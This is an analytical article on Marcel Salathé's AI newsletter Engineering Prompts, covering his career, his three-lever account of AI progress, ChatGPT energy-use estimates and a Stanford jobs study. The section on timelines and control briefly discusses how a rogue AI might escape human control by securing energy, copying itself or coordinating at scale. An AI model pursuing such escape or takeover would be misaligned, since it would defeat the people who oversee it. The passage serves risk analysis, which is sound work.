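# Marcel Salathé's newsletter Engineering Prompts and his writing on AI progress

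## What is Engineering Prompts, and who writes and reads it?

Engineering Prompts is a newsletter about artificial intelligence by Marcel Salathé, a Swiss epidemiologist who co-directs the AI Center at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It appears on Substack, an email and web publishing platform, and is free to read. Salathé writes about why AI systems keep improving, how much electricity ChatGPT uses, whether AI is taking young people's jobs, and what a small country should do about its dependence on foreign technology. He also posts on Bluesky, and in 2025 he published a book on AI for general readers.

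Most of this concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on text until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. Thomas Schiex, in introductory slides for the French research institute INRAE, puts the training text at more than 45 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take about 450,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. He adds that ChatGPT makes up an answer when its training hasn't given it a good one, so fluent text from a model can still be false.

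An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model proposes an action, the software around it performs it and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. In *Training, Reasoning, Coordination*, an Engineering Prompts post from late 2025, Salathé says the appeal of using several agents is that of ordinary division of labour, in which one agent does the research and others write, edit and check facts.

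### From epidemics to AI

Salathé, born in Basel in 1975, trained as a biologist and took a doctorate in population genetics and evolutionary biology at ETH Zurich. According to RegHorizon's short biography, *Marcel Salathé*, he then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, took a faculty post at Penn State's Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics in 2010, spent another half-year at Stanford in 2014, and became an associate professor in the summer of 2015 at EPFL, where he heads the Digital Epidemiology Lab.

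Digital epidemiology is the study of disease through the data people leave behind on social media, phones and other devices. A 2012 paper with Salathé as lead author introduced the term, but he had already been doing this kind of work. In a 2010 paper, he and colleagues mapped close contacts in a high school, the kind through which flu spreads. In a 2011 paper, he and Shashank Khandelwal measured attitudes to vaccination from social media posts and examined what those attitudes meant for outbreaks.

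Salathé used machine learning as a tool in this research. In 2016 he, Sharada Mohanty and David Hughes published a study that used deep learning to detect plant diseases in photographs. Deep learning relies on many-layered neural networks, which also underlie language models. He has since used AI to track what people eat in medical studies, and he co-founded AIcrowd, a company that posts AI problems on its platform for outside data scientists to solve.

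The COVID-19 pandemic made Salathé well known in Switzerland. He led the digital epidemiology group of the national science task force, and Swiss media quoted him more than any other scientist in the first year of the pandemic. He also belonged to DP-3T, a group that designed a way for phones to warn their owners of contact with an infected person while protecting privacy. RegHorizon credits the group with the foundation of the exposure notification system that Apple and Google built into their phones. Salathé was the scientific lead of SwissCovid, the Swiss government's app, which ran on that system. He had therefore worked on a Swiss public service that depended on American platforms years before he wrote about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to develop and deploy AI without outside constraint.

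Alongside his research, he has spent much of his time teaching people outside the university. In 2016 he founded the EPFL Extension School, which offers online courses in digital skills, and he was its academic director for five years. According to podcast notes on Fountain, he founded it because EPFL has a mandate to educate the Swiss population as well as its own students. He also started the Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference on practical uses of machine learning that has grown into one of the larger ones in Europe.

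The EPFL AI Center names two founders, Salathé and Pascal Frossard, a professor of electrical engineering. Its mission covers research, AI teaching across EPFL, and links with Swiss companies and public bodies. Frossard works more directly on the technology than Salathé does, and his research interests include interpretable machine learning, the study of how to make a trained model's workings understandable. EPFL's repository entry *Salathé, Marcel* lists Salathé as the centre's academic co-director. The one course on his staff page, EPFL's *Marcel Salathé*, is still digital epidemiology. It covers classical principles, computational modelling and current digital methods, and students build their own prototype.

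This is good preparation for a fair part of what he writes about. Epidemiologists work with curves that look exponential and then bend, make estimates from patchy data, and have to ask whether an apparent effect has some other cause. The same skills apply to benchmark charts, estimates of the energy a ChatGPT request uses, and the claim that AI is behind a fall in young people's employment. His background may also be why he pictures AI progress as a set of overlapping S-curves, which start slowly, speed up and level off, as the running total of cases in an epidemic often does.

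His background is less helpful for judging what happens inside the leading AI companies. He has spent his career in universities and start-ups and has never worked at a lab that trains the most advanced models. When he argued in the late-2025 post that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had brought only modest gains, he relied on an estimate that it took about ten times the computation of GPT-4, the price OpenAI charged for it, and its benchmark results. Nearly all outside commentators have to work this way. He sees what the companies release but little of what they have tried or held back, so he is more reliable when describing a trend than when predicting its end. He is also not a labour economist or an energy engineer, so the strength of his arguments on those subjects depends on the data he cites.

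He also has a stake in the subject. The notes to a podcast interview, Swisspreneur's *EP #424* (2024), describe him as a start-up founder and investor as well as a professor. The episode is titled *Universities Are the Key to Switzerland's Success*, and one chapter covers budget cuts at Swiss universities. In the newsletter, he tells governments to put money into education and research. He may well be right, but he is also arguing for his own institution.

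### The newsletter

The title reverses the phrase "prompt engineering", the craft of wording instructions to a language model. The newsletter's motto is "Figuring out the age of AI in real time", and Salathé does respond to news fairly quickly. He wrote *Training, Reasoning, Coordination* the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model, and he answered a much-discussed Stanford paper on AI and jobs about a week after it came out.

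Because Salathé writes this fast, he often has little to go on the first day except the company's own announcement. He partly makes up for this by saying how well supported his claims are. In the GPT-5.2 post, he introduces one part with "Now we get speculative." There he quotes OpenAI on "more reliable agentic workflows", takes the phrase as a sign of where the industry expects its next gains, and tells readers that solid evidence for those gains is still missing. A non-specialist can tell from this which parts of the post to rely on.

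It is unclear how often Salathé publishes the newsletter. The newsletter directory Reletter, in its entry *Engineering Prompts*, labels it weekly, but dates the four latest posts on its list to seven, six, four and four months earlier, which is closer to one a month. Reletter also counts 55 issues, but its list leaves out the post of late 2025, so the count is out of date and the true total is probably somewhat higher.

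The date of the first issue is uncertain. At one post a month, 55 issues would take more than four years, which would put the start well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A newsletter with "prompts" in its name is unlikely to be that old, so Salathé almost certainly published more often in its earlier days. His post on the energy use of a ChatGPT request also suggests this, since it opens with links to four earlier pieces on the same question, all from the previous few months.

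Salathé offers a free subscription and a paid one, and he urges readers to take the paid one, though it gives them nothing extra. He ends each post, including *AI Sovereignty* (2025), with a note that all content will stay free and that the money directly funds activities related to the EPFL AI Center. A paid subscription is therefore closer to a donation, although Reletter lists the newsletter as "freemium", which normally means that paying readers get more.

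Under this arrangement, Salathé has no paywalled material to tease and no obvious need to alarm people into subscribing. It also makes the newsletter partly a channel for the institutions he helps run. The post on AI progress begins with an advertisement for the February 2026 summit of the Applied Machine Learning Days, followed by news of his book.

### Its readers

The visible response is small. For the four posts on its list, Reletter shows these figures:

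| Subject of the post | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use of a ChatGPT request | 15 | 3 |
| AI sovereignty as an illusion | 9 | 4 |
| The Stanford paper on jobs | 9 | 2 |
| AI sovereignty as a matter of degree | 3 | 0 |

These numbers do not measure readership. Many people read a newsletter in their inbox and never open the web page where the like button is, and Salathé evidently hears from readers in other ways. He began the second sovereignty post by reporting that the first, which had nine likes and four comments, had "resonated with many readers" and was easy to misread. He wrote the second post to clear up the misreading, and it drew a smaller visible response than the other three posts.

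The comments give a slight idea of who reads the newsletter. Under the post on AI progress, one person thanks Salathé for making the material accessible to "us, non tech people". Under the first sovereignty post, a reader who sells or installs AI systems agrees completely and describes a customer meeting the day before that spent an hour on what would happen if the United States cut off access, while the actual project made no progress. A third commenter calls that post a good contribution to the discussion. All three address Salathé by his first name.

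All three are friendly, and none of them tests his reasoning. People who comment under a small newsletter tend to like it already, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that his arguments are sound.

### The book

The book has probably reached a wider public. The German edition, *Kompass Künstliche Intelligenz*, came out in 2025, and its subtitle calls it a travel guide through a world in crazy times. The French edition is titled *IA: Comment ne pas perdre le nord*, which means roughly "AI: how not to lose your bearings". In late 2025 Salathé reported in Engineering Prompts that the German version was fifth on the Swiss bestseller list. He was then working on an English translation and hoped to release it early in 2026. It is unclear whether that edition has appeared.

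According to a bookseller's description of the German edition, people are for the first time creating an intelligence whose abilities come close to their own in many fields, and the consequences are only beginning to show. Salathé explains how AI works, how far it has already entered daily life, and what problems and opportunities it brings. He aims to help readers understand the technology so that they can use it without being ruled by it and have some say in what happens next.

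The German edition has enthusiastic endorsements from people including the bestselling author Rolf Dobelli, the Logitech founder Daniel Borel, and two former presidents of EPFL, Patrick Aebischer and Martin Vetterli. Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, and Aebischer and Vetterli used to run the institution where Salathé works, so the praise is little evidence of how an independent reader would find the book.

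Pascal Couchepin, a former member of the Swiss federal government, is a more useful source because he expresses a reservation. In *How do you keep up with AI?* (2026), a column for the Swiss magazine *Le Regard Libre*, he calls the book readable and well informed by science. He also quotes Salathé's statement that AI is, without exaggeration, the most important invention in human history, and says it shows conviction "and perhaps a little temerity". Couchepin writes as a general reader with long political experience, so his verdict is a fair guide to whether the book works for its intended readers, but a weaker guide to whether its technical explanations are right.

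He has a case on the point about temerity, and Salathé's own newsletter supports it. In the post on AI progress, Salathé writes that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, and that people went from hunting and gathering to landing on the Moon because of language, writing, institutions and knowledge built up across generations. That gives writing a strong claim to first place among inventions, since nearly every later one depended on it, including AI. Salathé's statement is easier to defend as a forecast. The ranking could well turn out right if AI systems come to do much of the world's inventing themselves, but that depends on how far and how fast they keep improving. Salathé is noticeably more careful on that subject in the newsletter than in the book. He presents his scheme for thinking about AI progress as a simple mental model, without making grand claims about intelligence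 or setting a date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas.

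## How does Salathé explain AI progress, and has his account held up?

Well before ChatGPT, Salathé expected AI to spread through ordinary life. In *Our entire world will be driven by AI in 2050*, Riedl (2020) interviewed him about his claim that nearly everyone would soon need computational and data skills. The title comes from his forecast, which is too early to check. By 2023 he was explaining to other researchers how the new models worked, and those explanations are easier to test.

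In *ChatGPT*, a talk to the faculty of the Swiss School of Public Health, Salathé (2023) called the system a milestone with enormous potential for research and public health. To explain next-word prediction, he showed a news sentence about the Swiss finance minister that breaks off at "so Switzerland can join the", which has many plausible endings. The ending became easy to guess when he added the preceding sentence, about almost 140 countries signing up to an OECD deal on a minimum company tax. A language model similarly uses the preceding text to predict a word, adds that word to the text, and uses the longer text to predict the next one. The text it can take into account is its context, which Salathé put at about 12,000 words for GPT-3.5 and 24,000 for GPT-4.

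He also showed how fast the models had grown. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many. The training text grew about 127-fold in the same period. He put question marks for GPT-4 because OpenAI had stopped publishing such figures. He told his audience that only companies could afford pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that developers then improved the result with further training on selected examples. He cited Orca, a Microsoft model trained on GPT-4's answers, including the reasoning in them. The talk is a sound introduction for its date, though he mistakenly lists Google's chatbot Bard as Microsoft's.

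His Bluesky posts of December 2024 were more about where models fall short. He reported a question on which stronger models were more confidently wrong, and he doubted the value of very long context windows. This is only one question, and a model can get worse on a particular item while improving on average, but benchmark averages do hide failures of this kind. He also complained that the "hype cycle" had put managers off investing. The hype cycle is a well-known chart on which expectations of a new technology shoot up, collapse and partly recover. His complaint seems fair, since the chart doesn't show what a given model can do. A year later he presented curves showing AI capability.

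### The three levers

In the December 2025 Engineering Prompts post on AI progress, Salathé describes three levers that developers are "turning up" to get the next jump in capability. Training means building a bigger model, using more data and training for longer. Reasoning means letting the model think for longer when it answers, and coordination means having several models and tools work together. He draws the levers as three overlapping S-curves. In his account, when the returns on one lever start to shrink, the best gains come from the next.

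Salathé cites the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as evidence that scaling up training worked, as well as the "scaling laws" that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found, which describe how performance improves predictably with scale. He bases his case for a limit mainly on GPT-4.5, but also cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet.

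For reasoning, he starts with OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024. OpenAI trained it to work through a problem in writing before answering. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is adjusted towards whatever earns a reward. Working for longer takes more computation, called test-time compute. OpenAI published a chart on which accuracy rises in a straight line as test-time compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale, grows. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise described the result as a scaling law similar to the one for training.

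A log-linear relation of this sort means that each *multiplication* of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every tenfold increase adds 10 points:

accuracy = starting accuracy + 10 × log₁₀(compute)

Going from 1 unit of compute to 100 adds 20 points and takes 99 more units. The next 10 points take another 900 units, for a total of 1,000. A straight line on such a chart therefore means that returns shrink from the start, and the line must eventually bend because accuracy can't pass 100 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI can replace the made-up 10 with a real figure, because the chart's compute axis has no numbers.

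Salathé's other main evidence for reasoning is DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model whose developers published their methods in the week before his post. Their reinforcement learning budget was equal to more than 10 percent of their pretraining budget. A high-compute version reached gold-medal level at the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. He concludes that further progress along the reasoning curve is still possible.

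He sees the same pattern behind both levers. Someone has an idea, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and then more computation produces most of the progress. He connects this with computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which use more computation tend to beat clever tricks. He says nobody yet knows what the idea will be for coordination.

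### Do his figures check out?

Salathé's claims mostly hold up. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o on input tokens ($75 versus $2.50 per million) and 15 times as much on output tokens, which explains the range of 15 to 30 that he gives. DeepSeek's paper also supports what he takes from it.

Salathé's scores for o1 match OpenAI's announcement almost word for word, and Every's *OpenAI’s o1 Model, Explained* (2024) repeated two of them the day after the launch. But the models OpenAI released that September were o1-preview and o1-mini, as Willison (2024) recorded on launch day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The 89th percentile score for competitive programming is for the full o1, which came out in December. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, the preview ranked in the 62nd percentile, so the model people could use was a good deal weaker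 at this than Salathé's sentence suggests.

Salathé's claim that o1 placed in the top 500 on the qualifier for the US Mathematical Olympiad relies on a result for which OpenAI had the model make 1,000 attempts at each problem and used a separately trained scoring function to choose among them. This method produced the 93 percent score required for the placing. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* gives o1's score on the exam as 74 percent, which OpenAI's announcement explains as the result with one attempt per problem. The higher score supports Salathé's point that using more computation on an answer improves it. But choosing among many attempts also resembles coordination, his third lever, so reasoning and coordination are less distinct than three separate curves suggest.

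The reasoning lever also covers two uses of compute. Salathé defines it as more thinking when the model answers, which happens with every request. DeepSeek's 10 percent went to reinforcement learning, which happens once, before release. The two are related, because a model has to learn to reason before long reasoning helps it, but they could reach their limits at different times.

### Had training stopped being the main lever?

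Salathé writes that training is no longer the dominant lever, and adds that he thinks this "isn't controversial anymore". This is the weakest part of the post. He judges GPT-4.5 largely by its losing to o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. OpenAI's own launch figures, in percent, allow a second comparison, with its earlier model that did not reason at length:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high setting) |
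|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

The last column supports his view that reasoning was a far cheaper route to high scores, particularly in mathematics. The first two columns show gains of about 18 and 27 points without that kind of reasoning. "Modest" fairly describes GPT-4.5 as a product at its price, but these gains are too large to support the claim that further training had stopped improving models.

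GPT-4.5 may also have been a smaller step than earlier generations. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that pretraining compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, as Salathé says, it took half of such a step on a logarithmic scale, and one should have expected roughly half a generation's improvement. GPT-5 doesn't settle whether scaling still works either, because it was not a hundredfold scale-up. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published in August 2025, quotes Pandey to correct commentators who had read GPT-5's underwhelming launch as the end of scaling. The model still set a record for language models: it could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person two hours and seventeen minutes.

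Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, publicly said the opposite less than a month before Salathé wrote. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Vinyals credited better pretraining as well as better post-training, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". He had a product to promote, and he didn't say how much of the gain came from a larger model and how much from better methods, but his disagreement shows that Salathé's claim was still controversial. In the paper that Salathé uses as his best recent evidence for reasoning, DeepSeek's researchers write that their model has less world knowledge than its leading rivals because it had less training compute, and that they plan to scale up pretraining to fix this.

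His broader observation can still hold, because gains can shift to a new method without returns from the old one flattening. Take DeepSeek's proportions and suppose, again only for illustration, that pretraining has cost 100 units and reinforcement learning 10, and that a tenfold increase in either adds 10 points. Spending another 10 units on reinforcement learning would double its total and add about 3 points, while spending them on pretraining would add about 0.4. Reinforcement learning adds more only because so little has been spent on it so far, and the advantage disappears once spending on the two is equal. In this example, developers return to pretraining after a while, and neither method has to run out of gains.

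CSET expected something like this in September 2024, when it described the next phase as massive investment in training combined with heavy, continuous spending on generating answers. This seems more accurate than treating training scaling as a method whose time has passed. Laboratories rarely publish how they divide their spending, so outsiders can't say how much of the progress in 2026 came from training and how much from generating answers. The non-technical reader who thanked Salathé under the post could easily conclude that making models bigger no longer helps, although Salathé says that training scaling "isn't dead".

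### The bet on coordination

Salathé calls the third lever a bet, and he bases it mainly on his analogy with human institutions. He also cites signs of where the industry was heading. DeepSeek, for example, built more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 complex prompts to train its model to use tools. But he admits that many promising systems of agents fail to scale.

The analogy is imperfect. People in an institution know different things and make different mistakes, which is much of the reason for having them check each other. If two checkers each independently miss one error in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But two copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, so the second check may add very little. The question Salathé posted about on Bluesky illustrates this, because a thousand copies of a confidently wrong model would mostly agree with each other. Developers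 can reduce the problem by mixing different models or giving the agents outside tests to run.

Events in 2026 make the bet look better than when he wrote. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running on its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for gene editing. Salathé is particularly interested in this kind of work. His 2025 CERN talk, *Working in science in the age of AI*, was about how AI is changing the nature of scientific work as well as its tools.

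Whether the find is new is disputed. CNN reported in October 2026 that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude does not train on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

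Even if Anthropic is right on every point, the case is weak evidence for coordination in Salathé's sense. Using many agents clearly made the work faster, since they put in about 20,000 hours in total, which would have taken one agent more than two years. But a database search splits easily into largely independent pieces, whereas people in the institutions of his analogy build on one another's work, which is harder to organise.

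Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes a job whose parts have to fit together. Sumner moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner is not neutral, though a finished program is easier to inspect than a scientific claim. Translating existing software is also a favourable case for AI, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

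Neither case shows how much coordination contributed, because the models had also improved so much. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, against a previous high of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this release equaled about four months of progress at that rate. A better model makes fewer mistakes at each step and can stay on a long task without help, and either could explain a faster port. Human history is a clearer case because brains hardly changed while institutions did. For a comparable test in AI, researchers would have to keep the model and the total amount of computation fixed, change only the number of agents and how they divide the work, and see whether results improve in a regular way, as they did for reasoning in the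 o1 chart.

### Timelines, control and extinction

Salathé gives no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2025 post, but he was less guarded in *AI as an Existential Opportunity*, an Engineering Prompts post from mid-2023. There he lays out the first steps of the case for alarm: AI is developing faster than anyone expected, it can help improve itself, and it will pass human intelligence within a few years. He writes that "up to this point, it's hard to disagree", and adds that most people now expect AGI in a few years. That is close to a forecast, though he names no year. He left timelines out of the 2025 post, but this doesn't show that he changed his mind.

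He rejects the next step, from AGI to human extinction, as "without basis in reality". He argues that humans owe their power more to cooperation and accumulated knowledge than to intelligence. An AGI would also depend on infrastructure that humans built, he says, and humans would have AI of their own, so he thinks it "overwhelmingly likely" that they would win a conflict with a rogue system. He worries more about people using AI against other people. In the long run, he expects humans to merge with AI through brain implants and live far better lives as a result.

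The argument about infrastructure has some force for as long as people run the power stations and chip factories. His own later work undermines the argument about cooperation. If cooperation made humans powerful, and if AI systems could gain "civilization-scale capability" by coordinating, as he suggests in the 2025 Engineering Prompts post, then they could acquire the advantage that he said had protected humans. He doesn't connect the two posts. His bet on the third lever may fail, in which case the earlier reassurance stands, but it is hard for both to be right.

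Salathé also argues from AI's record. He had told the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin that AI had killed nobody so far, while infectious diseases kill millions every year. As an epidemiologist, he has good reason to care about that comparison, and it is a strong argument for spending money on pandemics. But it is weak evidence about an event that would happen only once. Salathé seems to see this, because he ends the post by asking researchers to study the worst scenarios more rigorously, breaking them into steps and estimating the risk of each. A rogue AI would need its own energy supply and a way to copy itself, for instance, and people could make both harder to get. This proposal is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of the risk, because the calculation is only worth doing if he doesn't already know that the answer is zero. As an invented example, if a disaster needed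 four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of following the one before, the total risk would be about 6 percent.

His remaining argument is that anyone who really believed in a risk of extinction would drop everything else, and since hardly anyone does, most people must not believe in it. But people who wear seat belts take a small risk of death seriously without giving their whole lives to it. The public mood has also changed since 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, after millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent and sometimes far higher. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, triggered the panic. The reaction makes it harder to claim that hardly anyone takes these estimates seriously, though it doesn't show that they are right.

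The 2023 post has little technical content on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Salathé accepts that people may not fully control every system but trusts that they will control most. His recommendations are mainly institutional: stronger international cooperation, consistent enforcement of existing laws, and more effort on beneficial uses such as medical AI. The EPFL AI Center has since taken a similar approach by starting a citizens' assembly on AI. The center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that participants use AI heavily but worry about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, and that they produced 20 concrete proposals for regulating and supporting AI.

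He was still confident about control in October 2025, when the Swiss expert platform Avis d'experts headlined an item with his words "We've never lost control, and I don't see why we should today". The record of earlier technologies is a reasonable starting point, but it is a less reliable guide if AI is the most important invention in human history, as Couchepin quotes him saying. AI agents can also carry out long tasks on their own, which a printing press or a power station could not.

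## What does he say about ChatGPT's energy use and AI's effect on jobs?

In 2025 Salathé wrote about the electricity ChatGPT uses to answer a request and the fall in employment among young workers whose jobs AI can do. Both figures had alarmed many people, and he told readers that the popular account of each was wrong. He was right about the electricity, at least for the short text answers most people were getting at the time. The jobs question is harder, and later data only partly support him.

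### Where the old energy figure came from

For about two years, the usual figure for a ChatGPT request was 3 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 18 minutes. It goes back to a 2023 commentary by Alex de Vries in the journal *Joule*, and de Vries had not measured anything. As Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) explains, he started from an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers with Nvidia A100 chips and used 564 megawatt-hours a day. He then divided by an estimated 195 million daily requests:

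564,000,000 Wh ÷ 195,000,000 requests ≈ 2.9 Wh per request

De Vries called this "at most" 2.9 Wh, but other people often dropped the qualification. The division is correct, but the inputs were high. The daily total works out to 6.5 kilowatts per server, which means every server ran at full power around the clock. The workload behind the estimate had 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, and the output alone is about 1,500 words, according to PC Gamer. Few people get an answer that long to an ordinary question.

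The same figure fits the claim that ChatGPT needs ten times as much electricity as a Google search, since Google estimated in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh. Salathé was correcting a claim made by his own university, EPFL. Its article *Can energy-hungry AI help cut our energy use?*, published in the university's magazine and on its homepage, opens with that claim.

### How to get to 0.3 watt-hours

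In February 2025, Epoch AI redid the estimate for GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The calculation has five steps:

1. GPT-4o uses perhaps 100 billion parameters for each token it produces. Each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations, so one token takes 200 billion.
2. A typical answer has about 500 tokens, or a page of text, which makes 100 trillion operations.
3. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second at best. Chips answering chat requests spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch assumed 10 percent of that speed. The answer then takes one chip about one second.
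4. The chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws up to 1,500 watts. Epoch assumed 70 percent of that, or 1,050 watts.
5. Running at 1,050 watts for one second uses 1,050 joules. There are 3,600 joules in a watt-hour, so the answer costs about 0.3 Wh.

Most of the difference from the old figure comes from the first two steps. SemiAnalysis had assumed 175 billion parameters and answers four times as long, which together require seven times as much computation. Newer chips account for much of the rest. Epoch considered 0.3 Wh a rather pessimistic estimate for ordinary requests and warned that long inputs and reasoning models could use much more.

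Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote in a blog post of 10 June 2025 that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed having a real number and called it "several orders of magnitude" below most estimates. That overstates the gap with the best-known estimate, which was 8.5 times as high, or slightly less than one order of magnitude. Mytton also listed details Altman had left out, including which models and period the average covers and whether it includes training.

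Salathé's post, *The average ChatGPT request uses ~0.34Wh*, dates from around the same time. He opens it by saying that he had dug through "various sources and papers" and "finally estimated" the consumption of a simple, text-only request. The number in his title, however, is almost certainly Altman's, because nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated the second digit. In Epoch's calculation, lengthening the answer from 500 to 600 tokens raises the result from 0.30 to 0.35 Wh. Most likely, Salathé's own estimate came out close enough for him to trust Altman's.

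That agreement gives Altman's figure some support, since he had an interest in a low number and gave no method, while Epoch had arrived at nearly the same value four months earlier without OpenAI's data. A check based on the total number of chips is much weaker. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley assumed that Microsoft and OpenAI had 800,000 H100-class chips and used them only to answer a billion ChatGPT prompts a day, which gave a ceiling of 13.4 Wh per prompt. He counted only the 700 watts that each chip draws; with Epoch's 1,500 watts, the ceiling would be about 29 Wh, too high to help decide between 0.34 and 2.9 Wh.

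### What the average leaves out

The restriction to "simple, text-only" requests is sensible, but unfortunately Salathé's title omits it. An average over all requests depends on the share of long ones, which can change quickly.

Reasoning models have changed energy use per request the most, because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. Global Footprint Network reports a median of 3.91 Wh for reasoning queries with about 5,000 output tokens, with the middle half of estimates between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. The figure is second-hand but plausible, because ten times as many tokens in Epoch's calculation gives 3 Wh. A reasoning answer can therefore use more electricity than the old estimate that Salathé was right to reject. If one request in ten were a reasoning query and the rest used 0.34 Wh, the average would be 0.70 Wh, twice the figure in his title.

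Some other uses are even further from the average. *How Much Energy Does AI Use?*, a personal blog post and therefore a weak source, gives more than 33 Wh for a long "deep research" query and nearly 1,000 Wh for a five-second video. The video would use as much energy as about 2,900 of Salathé's requests. Still images are less of a concern, since Masley notes that MIT Technology Review found less than 3 Wh for both image and text prompts.

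A per-request figure also leaves out training the model, making the chips and sending data over the network. In *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, Masley tried to include these and arrived at about 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt, still tiny compared with the emissions of an ordinary day.

All this changes little for someone wondering whether to feel guilty about using ChatGPT. Epoch estimates that a US household uses more than 28,000 Wh a day. A hundred simple requests would add about 0.1 percent to that, and a hundred reasoning requests about 1.4 percent. Ritchie reached a similar conclusion in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, even with the old estimate of 3 Wh per prompt. She found that ten prompts a day came to about 0.2 percent of the electricity Britain generates per person.

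Total demand also depends on the number of requests. At 0.34 Wh each, a billion requests a day would use 340 megawatt-hours a day, which is 60 percent of what SemiAnalysis had estimated for early ChatGPT, for five times as many requests. Further growth in use could easily bring the total back up to that estimate. Still, a billion requests a day would use only about 0.12 terawatt-hours a year, while the world's data centres use as much electricity as France, according to EPFL's article. Ritchie, whom Willison quotes, accepts that AI's total demand is a problem but says people querying chatbots are a relatively small part of it. Salathé's figure is therefore not enough to judge whether a country should worry about new data centres. That also depends on how much electricity goes to training, agents and video, and the companies publish very little about it.

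### What the Stanford study found

Salathé's post on jobs, *The Stanford AI Jobs Paper: It's Not What You Think*, is about *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a time, all at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to July 2025.

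The study's great strength is its large sample. It includes at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, whereas the US government's monthly survey covers about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track young workers in particular occupations reliably.

The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much a language model could help with their tasks. In the most exposed occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6 to 9 percent. Employment of young software developers fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022.

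These are raw changes, and a hiring freeze at technology firms could produce them without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore added a control for each firm in each month. If a firm cuts all its young staff by 10 percent, the control absorbs the cut, but if it cuts young programmers by 20 percent and young maintenance workers by 5 percent, the difference remains. With this control, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to those in the least exposed. (The body of the paper gives 12 log points, a measure of proportional change, which converts to a fall of about 11 percent.) The control can't remove a shock that hits young programmers harder than their colleagues for reasons other than AI, such as a firm having hired too many of them during the pandemic.

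The study also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Entry-level employment fell where people mostly handed tasks over to the model, and grew where they mostly used it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces "book-learning", which is mainly what new graduates have, more easily than know-how gained from experience.

### Is it what people thought?

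Salathé opens by mocking the reaction to the paper: "Software developers down 20%!", "Entry-level apocalypse!", "Gen Z is doomed!" He says the paper was "seemingly" showing that AI is killing jobs for young people. He could be criticizing the headlines or the idea that AI caused the decline, and the evidence is different for each.

Salathé's criticism of the headlines is clearly right. The 20 percent figure applies only to developers aged 22 to 25, while older developers were gaining jobs and total employment was growing. The researchers also wrote that factors other than AI might partly explain their results, so they would have little reason to object to his criticism.

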